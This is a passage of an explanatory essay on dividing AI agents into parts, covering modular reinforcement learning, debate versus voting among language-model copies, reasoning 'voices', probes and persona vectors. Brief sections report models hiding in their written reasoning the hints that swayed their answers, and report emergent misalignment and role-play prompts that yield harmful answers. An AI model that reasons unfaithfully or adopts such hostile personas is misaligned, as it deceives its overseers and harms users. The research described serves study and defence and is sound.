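| All 2 away from target | 1 | 3 |
| One fixed at 20, two on target | 0.03 | 3 |

Dulberg and colleagues point out that the fixed level contributes no reward, because it never changes. On their formula, however, it also shrinks the monolithic agent's reward for every other improvement, to about a ninetieth of its former size in this example. The monolithic agent may have failed to recover partly because its reward had almost disappeared. The unfamiliar value of 20 was also among its inputs, so we cannot tell how much the smaller reward mattered. A monolithic agent whose reward was the fall in the sum of the four *d*² values would receive 3 in every row of the table. Testing it against the modular agent would show whether dividing the goal protects an agent from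 this kind of disturbance.

The monolithic agent also explored only by making random moves. Dulberg and colleagues mention other methods, such as giving an agent a bonus for exploring, and a single agent with such a bonus might not need four goals to explore well. Their explanation for the modular agent's success is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

The discount factor may have helped the modular agent more than the researchers intended. Its networks used standard deep Q-learning, in which each network learns as if the agent will next take the action that network rates highest. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting between equal amounts of food and water would be worth 0.5 × (5 + 5) = 5, no more than walking to either. So the setting that suited the monolithic agent was also just low enough to keep a divided agent from getting stuck in that simple case. It also made both agents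 very short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away counted for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how the two designs would compare on tasks that need long plans.

Predicting one need is easier for a network than predicting the combined effect on four, even with identical inputs. A third design could separate this advantage from the effect of rival goals. It would have one network for each need, but every network would learn from the moves the agent actually makes, as in Sarsa. If this agent explored as well as the modular one, separate predictions would be enough to explain the result. If it explored less well, part of the benefit would come from having subagents that each learn to pursue their own need.

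### A separate part for beliefs

An agent can also have one goal and a separate component that tracks the world. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) tested this design in a task that macaques had also learned. A target appears for 0.3 seconds on a virtual ground plane, between one and four metres away. The subject then steers with a joystick to where the target was, and gets a reward for stopping within 65 centimetres of it. Because there are no lasting landmarks, the subject must work out its position from the texture moving past and its own joystick commands.

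Each artificial agent consists of an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which learns how much reward a movement is likely to bring and uses this to train the actor. The researchers built both the actor and the critic in two ways. In the whole version, a single recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps, does everything. In the divided version, a recurrent network passes its output to a second network that has no memory. Only the recurrent network can track the agent's position, so the agent's belief about where it is must form there. In the divided critic, only the second network receives the movement being evaluated, so the first cannot work out that movement's value. Combining the two kinds of actor with the two kinds of critic gave four agents. The parts of each agent are modules rather than subagents because they all serve the same reward.

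To keep track of its position, an agent has to combine what it sees with what it expects from its last command. The best way to do so here is close to a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the more reliable source:

believed speed = *K* × observed speed + (1 − *K*) × predicted speed,

where *K* = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₒ), and σₚ and σₒ are the typical sizes of the errors in prediction and observation. During training these were 40 and 20 centimetres per second, so *K* should be 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8. If the joystick command should produce a speed of 100 and the agent sees the ground passing at 150, it should believe that it is moving at 140.

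The networks learned only from the rewards for the task. Nobody gave them this formula or trained them to predict their own movement. To find out how they weighed the two sources, Zhang and colleagues made each source noisier in turn and measured how much performance fell. The fully divided agent behaved like a filter that relies mainly on sight, as it should, because sight was the more reliable source. Agents with a whole critic relied more on their own commands.

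The researchers then froze the networks and tested them on two new tasks. In one, the joystick became 1.5 or 2 times as powerful. If a command that used to produce a speed of 100 now produced 200, then, leaving noise aside, an agent with a *K* of 0.8 would believe it was moving at 180. An agent with a *K* of 0.2 would believe it was moving at 120 and would tend to overshoot the target. In the other task, an outside force pushed and turned the agent for a second on its way to the target. In both tasks, agents with a divided critic made much smaller errors than the others. With the more powerful joystick, the fully divided agent did best, and its errors were similar to the monkeys'. When the researchers decoded each agent's believed position from the activity of its recurrent network, they found that agents with more accurate beliefs also performed better.

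After about 10,000 trials of the main training, the whole agent still gave its commands too much weight. After 100,000, it had learned suitable weights and did better in the new tasks, but it still did worse than the divided agent, especially when the researchers made those tasks harder. An actor trained by a whole critic also chose less efficient movements, even when the researchers gave it a ready-made Kalman filter to form its beliefs.

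In a further comparison, two critics had the same pair of networks and differed only in whether the first network received the movement under evaluation as input. The critic whose first network did not receive it did better, so the number of parts does not explain the difference. Confining the belief to one network without also confining the value to the other brought no benefit. All the designs had a similar number of parameters, so size does not explain these differences either.

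The experiment is good evidence for a separate belief component in this task, but weaker evidence for a component that updates a world model. The recurrent network kept revising its estimate of where the agent was, but it did not learn that the joystick had become more powerful, because its connections could no longer change. The divided agent succeeded by relying on visual input when its predictions were out of date. An agent that updated its world model would have corrected the predictions, and could then have managed briefly without visual input. Monkeys coped with the new joystick from the first trial, so they may not have needed to relearn it either.

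### Agents that simulate what comes next

Unlike the navigation agents, MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, simulates moves before making them, using a model it has learned. It turns the current position into an internal code, then predicts how each possible move would change the code and what reward would follow. For each predicted position, it also estimates which moves look promising and how well the game is likely to turn out. It uses these predictions to search through many sequences of moves. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though it had to learn a substitute for the game rules that AlphaZero used in its search.

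DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, uses its world model mainly for training. The model learns to predict the agent's future sensory input and rewards, and an actor and a critic learn from the sequences it generates. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, the actor chooses actions without searching. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

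MuZero's model only has to predict what matters for its choices, such as rewards and good moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the picture on the screen. DreamerV3's model depends heavily on predicting the sensory input itself, which gives it something to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare. The belief module in the navigation experiment, by contrast, had to learn from the reward alone.

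These programs show that a separate learned simulator can support excellent performance, but not that an agent needs one. The theorems about many-goal agents imply that a capable agent must carry the information a world model would contain, but that information could be anywhere in the agent, and researchers have found signs of planning in networks with no separate simulator. MuZero and DreamerV3 also differ from undivided rivals in many other ways, including their training objectives, so comparing scores cannot isolate the effect of the separation the way the navigation experiment did.

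The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an agent divided into modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, an actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. The actor then revises its proposal to lower the cost. Other modules handle perception and short-term memory, and a configurator adjusts the rest to suit the task. The cost module can have several built-in terms, such as hunger and pain, which look like subagents. However, they all score the same predicted future, not separate futures in which the agent's next step serves only one of them. An agent that looked far enough ahead should therefore not get stuck between food and water.

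Recent evidence on this design is mixed. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which implements part of it, learned from a very large collection of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then use its predictions to plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects, even in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. This is a strong result for a separate world model, but the tasks were short and the system had far fewer modules than LeCun proposed. Fast-WAM is evidence against the design because, like DreamerV3, it can act well without running a simulator before each decision.

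### When separation is worth its cost

Dividing an agent helps most when the designer knows which information each part can do without. A complete table of values for the undivided house robot would have needed 10.8 million entries, too many for Humphrys's computer, while the tables for all eight subagents together had 1,440. But Humphrys had to decide what each subagent would sense. If he had given the fire subagent no information about smoke, he would have saved memory, but the robot would have let the house burn down. Laroche and colleagues also chose their subagents by hand, one for every fruit and ghost, and left it to future work to have an agent discover such divisions for itself.

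Problems arise when the best choice for one part depends on what the others will do. In Pac-Boy, a ghost subagent that learned from the agent's actual choices could not see the fruit, so it could not predict where the player would go next and kept the player further from the ghosts than necessary. A ghost subagent that learned as if it alone would act could steer the player past a ghost at close range. But fruit subagents could leave the player stuck if each learned that way. The two kinds of subagent therefore needed different degrees of independence, and Laroche and colleagues got very good results by letting the ghost subagents learn as if they alone would act while the fruit subagents learned from the agent's actual choices.

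Making every subagent short-sighted also kept the player moving, but it greatly reduced the value of distant fruit. With a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit five steps away is worth 0.4⁵, or about 0.01 of a point, compared with 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted subagents could no longer detect distant fruit. The far-sighted subagents that learned from the agent's real choices did better, even with noise ten times as large. This weakness did not show up in the experiment without noise because going to the nearest fruit is a decent plan in a simple maze.

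A division that suits one task can also be a handicap in another. Zhang and colleagues found that their whole agent beat the divided one when they made sight much less reliable than the joystick. The divided agent had correctly learned to rely on sight during training, and it kept doing so because its connections were frozen. The whole agent had wrongly learned to rely less on sight, which helped it in the new conditions. They also expect the whole agent to do better if the reward depended on stopping close to the centre of the target and speed no longer mattered, because the divided agent had learned to save time by stopping near the edge.

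## Language models that reason in several voices

The designers of those learning agents had to choose each part's inputs and goals. Dividing a language model takes much less work, because a developer can run one model several times and feed each run's output to the others. The boundaries between voices are then clear. A single model can also write reasoning that reads like a conversation, but then the reader has to find the voices in one continuous text.

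### How a debate works

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer the same question and then read one another's answers. Suppose three copies are asked the cost of 12 pens sold at three for £2.

1. Each copy answers alone, and they write £8, £8 and £6.
2. Each copy receives the question again, along with the other two answers and the reasoning behind them, and writes a new answer. The copy that wrote £6 may correct its mistake, or one of the others may adopt it.
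3. The copies repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes the most common final answer.

The copies, which researchers call agents, all have the same task of answering correctly. When they conflict, they disagree about what is true, unlike subagents with rival goals.

When three copies of a model debate for three rounds, they produce nine answers, so comparing the debate's result with a single copy's answer does not show whether the discussion helped. A fairer comparison is to run the model nine times independently and take the most common answer.

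### Debate against a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among copies of a language model with a vote on their first answers, taken before any debate. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions from seven tests. A single copy got 72.1 per cent right on average, and the vote got 76.9 per cent. The best of nine debate designs got only 73.8 per cent, despite using more computing than the vote. The effect varied by task, and that design beat the vote on commonsense questions, by 85.7 per cent to 83.0, but got 76 per cent on arithmetic, where the vote got 99.

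Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a larger comparison with 23 open models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds averaged 84.4 per cent, and a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8. The vote was clearly better on commonsense questions, with no clear difference on the other three tests. Both methods generated nine answers, but the debate processed 3.4 times as much text in total because each copy had to read the others' work.

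They also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long debates sometimes filled the space a model has for text, so it returned an empty answer, which the scorer marked wrong. In one comparison, this produced a deficit of 1.8 points that almost vanished when the models had more space.

Debate sometimes beats voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product attributes that the listings did not state. When each method made ten calls to the model, two agents debating for five rounds scored higher than a vote over ten answers. Designs with only two rounds scored between 85.2 and 86.8 per cent, about the same as the vote or worse.

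| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, five copies, best debate design | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, five copies, best debate design | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| 23 open models, nine answers per method | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o, ten calls per method | 85.7 | 87.9 | 86.7 |

We can estimate how much disagreement adds by comparing debate with voting, which involves no discussion. For the 23 open models, debate gained 4.0 points over a single answer and voting gained 4.4, so debate's gain can be explained without disagreement. For GPT-4o, debate gained 2.2 points, of which voting accounts for 1.0 and discussion for the other 1.2. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

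Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies of debates and other systems in which several agents communicate. These systems averaged 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used several independent answers or a matched budget. In 123 results, such a system had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of those it no longer led when compared with several sampled answers. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so the nine are not a random sample.

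One copy can also use the same budget for a single long line of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested methods on questions that required several linked facts. They gave each method an equal allowance of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes before it answers. With 2,000 tokens, one long chain averaged 42.1 per cent, a debate 40.3, and independent answers with a judge picking the best 37.2. With 10,000 tokens, the three were within a percentage point of each other. Tran and Kiela did not test voting, for which the judge was a weak substitute.

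Debate did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested. On the harder of the two tests, with 2,000 tokens, it scored 44.8 per cent, against 41.2 for the ordinary single chain. But a single chain told to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering scored 44.9. A model may therefore benefit from considering alternatives whether or not a second copy proposes them.

### Why discussion adds so little

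Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each copy keeps a weight for every possible answer. The copy gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight, and adds 1 to the weight each time it sees a copy give that answer.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. In the first round, each copy receives all five answers, including its own, and each answer adds 1 to the corresponding weight. On average three answers are right and two are wrong, which brings the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the copy's chance of being right at 60 per cent. That chance rises to 80 per cent if all five answers are right and falls to 40 per cent if only one is. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected chance of being right never changes, however long the debate lasts.

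The majority of five independent answers is right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single answer. If the copies debate for one round before voting, this falls to 67 per cent, because they have all seen the same answers and tend to make the same mistakes.

The proof assumes that the copies count answers and ignore arguments. If good arguments persuaded them more often than bad ones, debate would bring them closer to the truth. Ferreira and colleagues found some sign of this. A copy changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. However, copies that simply followed the majority would also correct more mistakes than they introduced, as long as the majority was usually right.

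To separate the effect of what the copies say to each other from the effect of writing more text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages between copies with messages about other questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B got 56.7 per cent of 250 questions right in a normal debate and 55.0 per cent with the irrelevant messages, a difference of about four questions. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1 per cent and used less text. In the normal debate, all five copies ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. A user who saw the independent answers disagree would have had a reason to be careful.

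More varied debaters did not solve the problem. Ferreira and colleagues gave copies of a model different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy fell. It fell furthest when the three personas were nearly identical, so the drop seems to come from adopting a persona at all. Teams of three different models did well, with 88.4 per cent accuracy, but a vote among the same models without discussion reached 89.4 per cent.

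Communication helps more when the agents know different things. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. The evidence given to all five favoured a wrong candidate, and each agent also had a different part of the evidence for the right one. Agents who voted independently were right only 1 per cent of the time. Those who debated were right 18.2 per cent of the time, which is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

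All five agents mentioned all their private evidence on only 6 per cent of questions. They also reinforced one another's mistakes. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its choice 4 per cent of the time in a real debate, but 63 per cent of the time when the messages were about something else. Dividing the evidence among the agents had made the problem hard, and the debate partly made up for this.

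### Societies of thought

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models do better than ordinary ones partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives.

They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems and asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the voices in it. This judge counted how often the text:

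- asked a question and then answered it
- changed to a different approach
- set one view against another, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
- brought conflicting views together

It then estimated how many perspectives were present, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five perspectives in the reasoning about one chemistry problem, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

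The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, and 21 points more likely to change approach. Both figures are adjusted for length. Kim and colleagues report a clear increase in conflict between views for a second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, but do not list one for DeepSeek-R1.

They tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and when there were two speakers, it attributed 82 per cent of the words to the right one. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test does not show how many the judge would count when one person thinks aloud, since that person may also write "wait, that can't be right" and start again.

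Kim and colleagues also tested whether the voices help, which counting them cannot show, by changing the model's internal activity. They used a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of features. One feature was active mostly in conversations, on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. The model played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

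This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but the feature may work by making the model check its answers. Amplifying it added almost six checks against the target to each piece of reasoning, and the model also backtracked more often. People write "Oh!" when they notice a mistake, even when they are alone. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a direct effect of the feature and a smaller share to checking and similar habits. However, any checking that the judge missed would be counted as a direct effect.

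Their comparison with other features also favours the simpler explanation. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than amplifying a randomly chosen non-conversational one. If conversation in general caused the improvement, we would expect a larger difference.

In another experiment, they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, and then rewarded the models for solving Countdown puzzles. The models trained on dialogues improved faster. After 150 steps of training on the puzzles, one of them reached 40 per cent accuracy, while the same model trained on monologues reached about 18 per cent. But their example of a monologue goes straight to the solution, so the dialogues may have helped by teaching the models to question a step and try another. A better comparison would use monologues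 with just as many doubts and fresh starts.

Even if the voices are useful, they are not clearly subagents. Training rewarded the whole text for a correct answer and did not reward the voices separately. A sceptical voice that appears when a calculation looks wrong, and disappears once the error is fixed, serves a function for the whole system. It is closer to a module, or to a persona, which researchers can sometimes find as a direction in a network's activity.

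### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, so something that influenced the answer may not appear in any of the voices. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and an earlier release of DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 per cent of the time.

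Tran and Kiela found that when Qwen3-30B and a multi-agent version both answered a question correctly, the correct answer appeared in Qwen3-30B's written reasoning only 74 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the reasoning may have contained the answer in different words. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes wrote the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one.

The split-brain patient who explained the shovel was also fluent and wrong about the cause of his choice. But he gave his explanation after pointing, whereas a model writes its reasoning before its answer and reads it back as it continues, so the text can affect the answer. The Countdown experiment cannot show whether it did, because the researchers changed the network's internal activity, which also changed the text. To test the text's effect, they could give the altered text to an unaltered model and see whether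 it finishes the puzzle correctly. They could also rewrite the text in a single calm voice while keeping every calculation and check. If accuracy held up, the conversational style would be incidental to it.

### Simulating a mind in conflict

Other researchers divide a language model to make it behave more like a person, including being unreasonable at times. *A Multi-Agent Psychological Simulation System for Human Behavior Modeling* (Hu, Tong and Xu, 2025) describes an "inner parliament" of agents that simulates students for trainee teachers to practise with. Each agent represents a psychological factor, such as fear of failure, anxiety about mathematics, persistence, or belief in one's own ability.

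When the teacher asks a question, every agent proposes a reaction. The agents then argue for a round or two, changing their positions and forming alliances, and the system writes a response that reflects whichever agent or alliance had the most influence. This arbitration rule is looser than adding up values, since nobody specifies how to measure influence. The agents also differ in kind, since fear of failure pushes for an outcome and is a plausible subagent, while fluency with basic algebra is more like a module.

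Hu and colleagues illustrate the system with a simulated student who is anxious about algebra but good at geometry. The student gives up when asked to solve 2*x* + 5 = 13, because the anxious agents win the debate, but answers confidently when asked for the area of a triangle. A teacher can read the debate afterwards to find out why. However, the designers had set the anxiety agent to react strongly to algebra and weakly to geometry, so the result mainly shows that the system follows its settings. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with real students, or with a single model given a paragraph about the same student, which might give up on algebra just as convincingly.

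*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) is inspired by Freud, but it uses one language model as a controller instead of splitting the decision between an id, an ego and a superego. The controller receives the situation, the character's beliefs and relationships, her current emotions, and two sets of memories, one factual and one emotional. Her standards are part of the description the controller reads, so no separate superego represents them.

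The main innovation is how the system chooses emotional memories. It finds the 30 memories most similar to the present situation, then keeps the 10 with the highest scores for emotional importance. In one scenario, a woman called Sara finds an unpaid electricity bill, and her husband says it is not a big deal. The system can then recall a childhood winter when the power was cut off, even if other memories match his words more closely.

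Amanlou and colleagues compared three versions of the system in three scenarios. The full version retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten memories they had marked in advance as critical to the conflict. A version that ignored emotional importance retrieved 5.0, and one that also merged the two sets of memories retrieved 6.7. The full version was almost certain to do well in Sara's case, because her critical memories all had importance scores of at least 0.82 and none of her other emotional memories scored above 0.78. Ranking by importance would therefore select the critical ones unless the first search had already dropped them.

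Five people then rated the characters' responses without knowing which version had produced them. The full version averaged 4.76 out of 5 and the others 4.62 and 4.60, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three versions used the same single controller, so the experiment tested a way of choosing memories, not a way of dividing the mind. Amanlou and colleagues could test the division by giving the same memories and standards to several arguing agents and asking people to rate the results blind. The inner parliament also needs a blind comparison, against a version that merges its agents into one.

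### Competition or checking

Voting works when a model's mistakes vary, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model solves a certain Countdown puzzle on 30 per cent of its attempts and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote over eight independent attempts will usually pick the wrong answer. Yet there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the eight is right, and checking the arithmetic will identify it.

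In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theoretical analysis, communication between agents can raise accuracy if the agents have different evidence, if an outside check accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones, or if the agents are different models that make different mistakes. None of these conditions requires the agents to compete. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams met the last condition, but voting still did slightly better than debate.

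For the models and questions in these tests, sampling several answers and checking them explains most of the improvement that researchers have credited to debate, and competition between parts has at most a small effect of its own. But most of the models were small, and the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't settle whether stronger models benefit more from debate. Nearly all the questions also had short answers that a program could count. Drafts of a business plan have no majority answer, so a critic who finds the flaw in one draft may help more than additional drafts would.

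## World models and personas found inside trained networks

Besides reading a model's written reasoning, researchers can study the activity inside the network, where each layer computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Any character or map of its surroundings that the network contains would be unlabeled, so researchers need ways to find it and to tell whether the network uses it.

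### Finding information and showing that a network uses it

A probe is a small program that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a probe for "the agent will turn left" subtracts one internal number from another. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the score is 2, and the probe predicts a left turn. If the probe keeps predicting correctly in new games, the activity contains information about the turn.

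A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Similarly, a mechanic can tell from a warm bonnet that a car has been running, but the warmth does not turn the wheels. A complicated probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the network's input.

An intervention changes the network's activity but keeps the input the same. Here, a researcher could change the two numbers to 1 and 3, which makes the score −2. If the agent then turns right, and random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, the network probably uses the information.

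The best-known early example comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing them a board or giving them a separate component to represent one. Probes of the networks' internal activity could still recover the position of the discs. When the researchers altered that activity to encode a different position, the predicted moves changed to match.

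### A plan inside a model-free agent

Predicting legal moves does not require a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent has no explicit world model. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

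The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe could also answer "never." Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that saw the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

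To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and a direction for the first step of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

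| Layer altered | Agent's route, learned directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, learned directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random directions, so some of them must have diverted the agent quite often. But the learned directions did much better on average in every layer, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a route changes after running into an obstacle.

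The arrows for the agent's route predict the agent's own behaviour, unlike the world model that Richens and colleagues' algorithm recovers. They are therefore a simple self-model, and they are in the same layers as the predictions about boxes.

The result is strong evidence that planning does not need a separate simulator. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents of this design beat MuZero, which has such a simulator, at Sokoban. But the design still helps, because the network's activity has the same grid layout as the board, so the agent did not have to learn a map from scratch. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

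### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict very well without a coherent model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. They use this example to argue that checking one move at a time is a poor test of whether a network has a coherent world model.

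Researchers trained networks on directions for taxi journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always gave a legal next turn. The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

The researchers then tested whether each network treated two different routes to the same intersection as equivalent. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can make the same further turns. The researchers also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

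| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Score for treating the two routes alike | Valid journeys, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A probe could therefore find the taxi's location in a network that failed to use it consistently. The score in the third column is strict because it depends on whether the network gives a turn a probability above 1 per cent. A turn that gets 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a difference.

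The evidence from the detours is more convincing. The shortest routes averaged roughly 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys would include at least one. That is close to the share that failed, which suggests that the network hardly ever recovered from a detour. A navigation program with a street map and a search procedure would plan again from the new position.

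Vafa and colleagues also tested Li's two Othello networks, which look similar on the older tests. The network trained on synthetic games treated different openings alike when they led to the same board, and it handled unexpected moves. The one trained on championship games usually treated such openings differently, and it failed immediately when given unexpected moves. In a 2025 study, Vafa and other researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity.

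Varied training routes seem to explain much of the difference between the taxi networks. The random-walk network was larger than the shortest-route network and had far more data. But the network trained on altered distances was just as large, had ten times as much data as the shortest-route network, and handled detours no better. Random walks include many unnecessary turns, so a network can learn from them where every street leads.

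A network can thus have a usable world model without a separate component for it, but an undivided network may learn only as much of one as its training rewards. None of these experiments settles whether a separate component helps to update the model. The Sokoban agent can change its plan when a wall appears because it sees the wall. If pushing a box began to move it two squares, the agent would have to change what it has learned about how boxes move, and Bush and colleagues did not test that.

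### Directions for character

Researchers can look for character traits in a network's activity, just as they look for plans. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a program finds this vector from a plain-language description of the trait. The program collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activity for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If two internal numbers average (4, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for the rest, the vector is (3, 0). Adding a multiple of the vector to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

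Developers can also use such vectors to detect unintended changes in a model's character after further training. In emergent misalignment, narrow training changes a model's character broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

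Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play every role under five different instructions and answer the same 240 questions under each. For each role, they averaged the activity in a middle layer over the responses that were sufficiently in character.

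Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation among these averages. In all three models, the main dimension had fantastical characters such as bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants. The "Assistant Axis" is the default assistant's average activity minus the average for all the other roles.

Pushing a model along this axis changed its behaviour. Qwen normally gave its own name even when told to be a debugger. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing the models towards the assistant made them less likely to comply with prompts asking them to play a harmful character. Without this push, those prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent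 for the same questions without the character.

A gentler method corrects the activity only when it has moved too far. Let *a* be the activity's position along the axis and τ the lowest position the researchers allow. They add

max(τ − *a*, 0)

to the position. If τ is 5, an activity at 3 moves up to 5, and one at 7 stays where it is. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

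The models also drifted from the assistant persona without anyone trying to trick them. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. Other language models played the users, so real conversations may differ. None of the three models tested was a frontier model, and none used extended reasoning.

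### Words a model is ready to say

To find a persona vector, researchers first choose a trait. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for everything a model could put into words. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity affects what the model says then or later. Suppose that raising one internal number by 0.1 raises the score for the word "spider" by 0.2 in one text and by 0.4 in another. The average effect is 0.3, or 3 for each unit of activity. For each layer, the lens uses

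*J* = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity),

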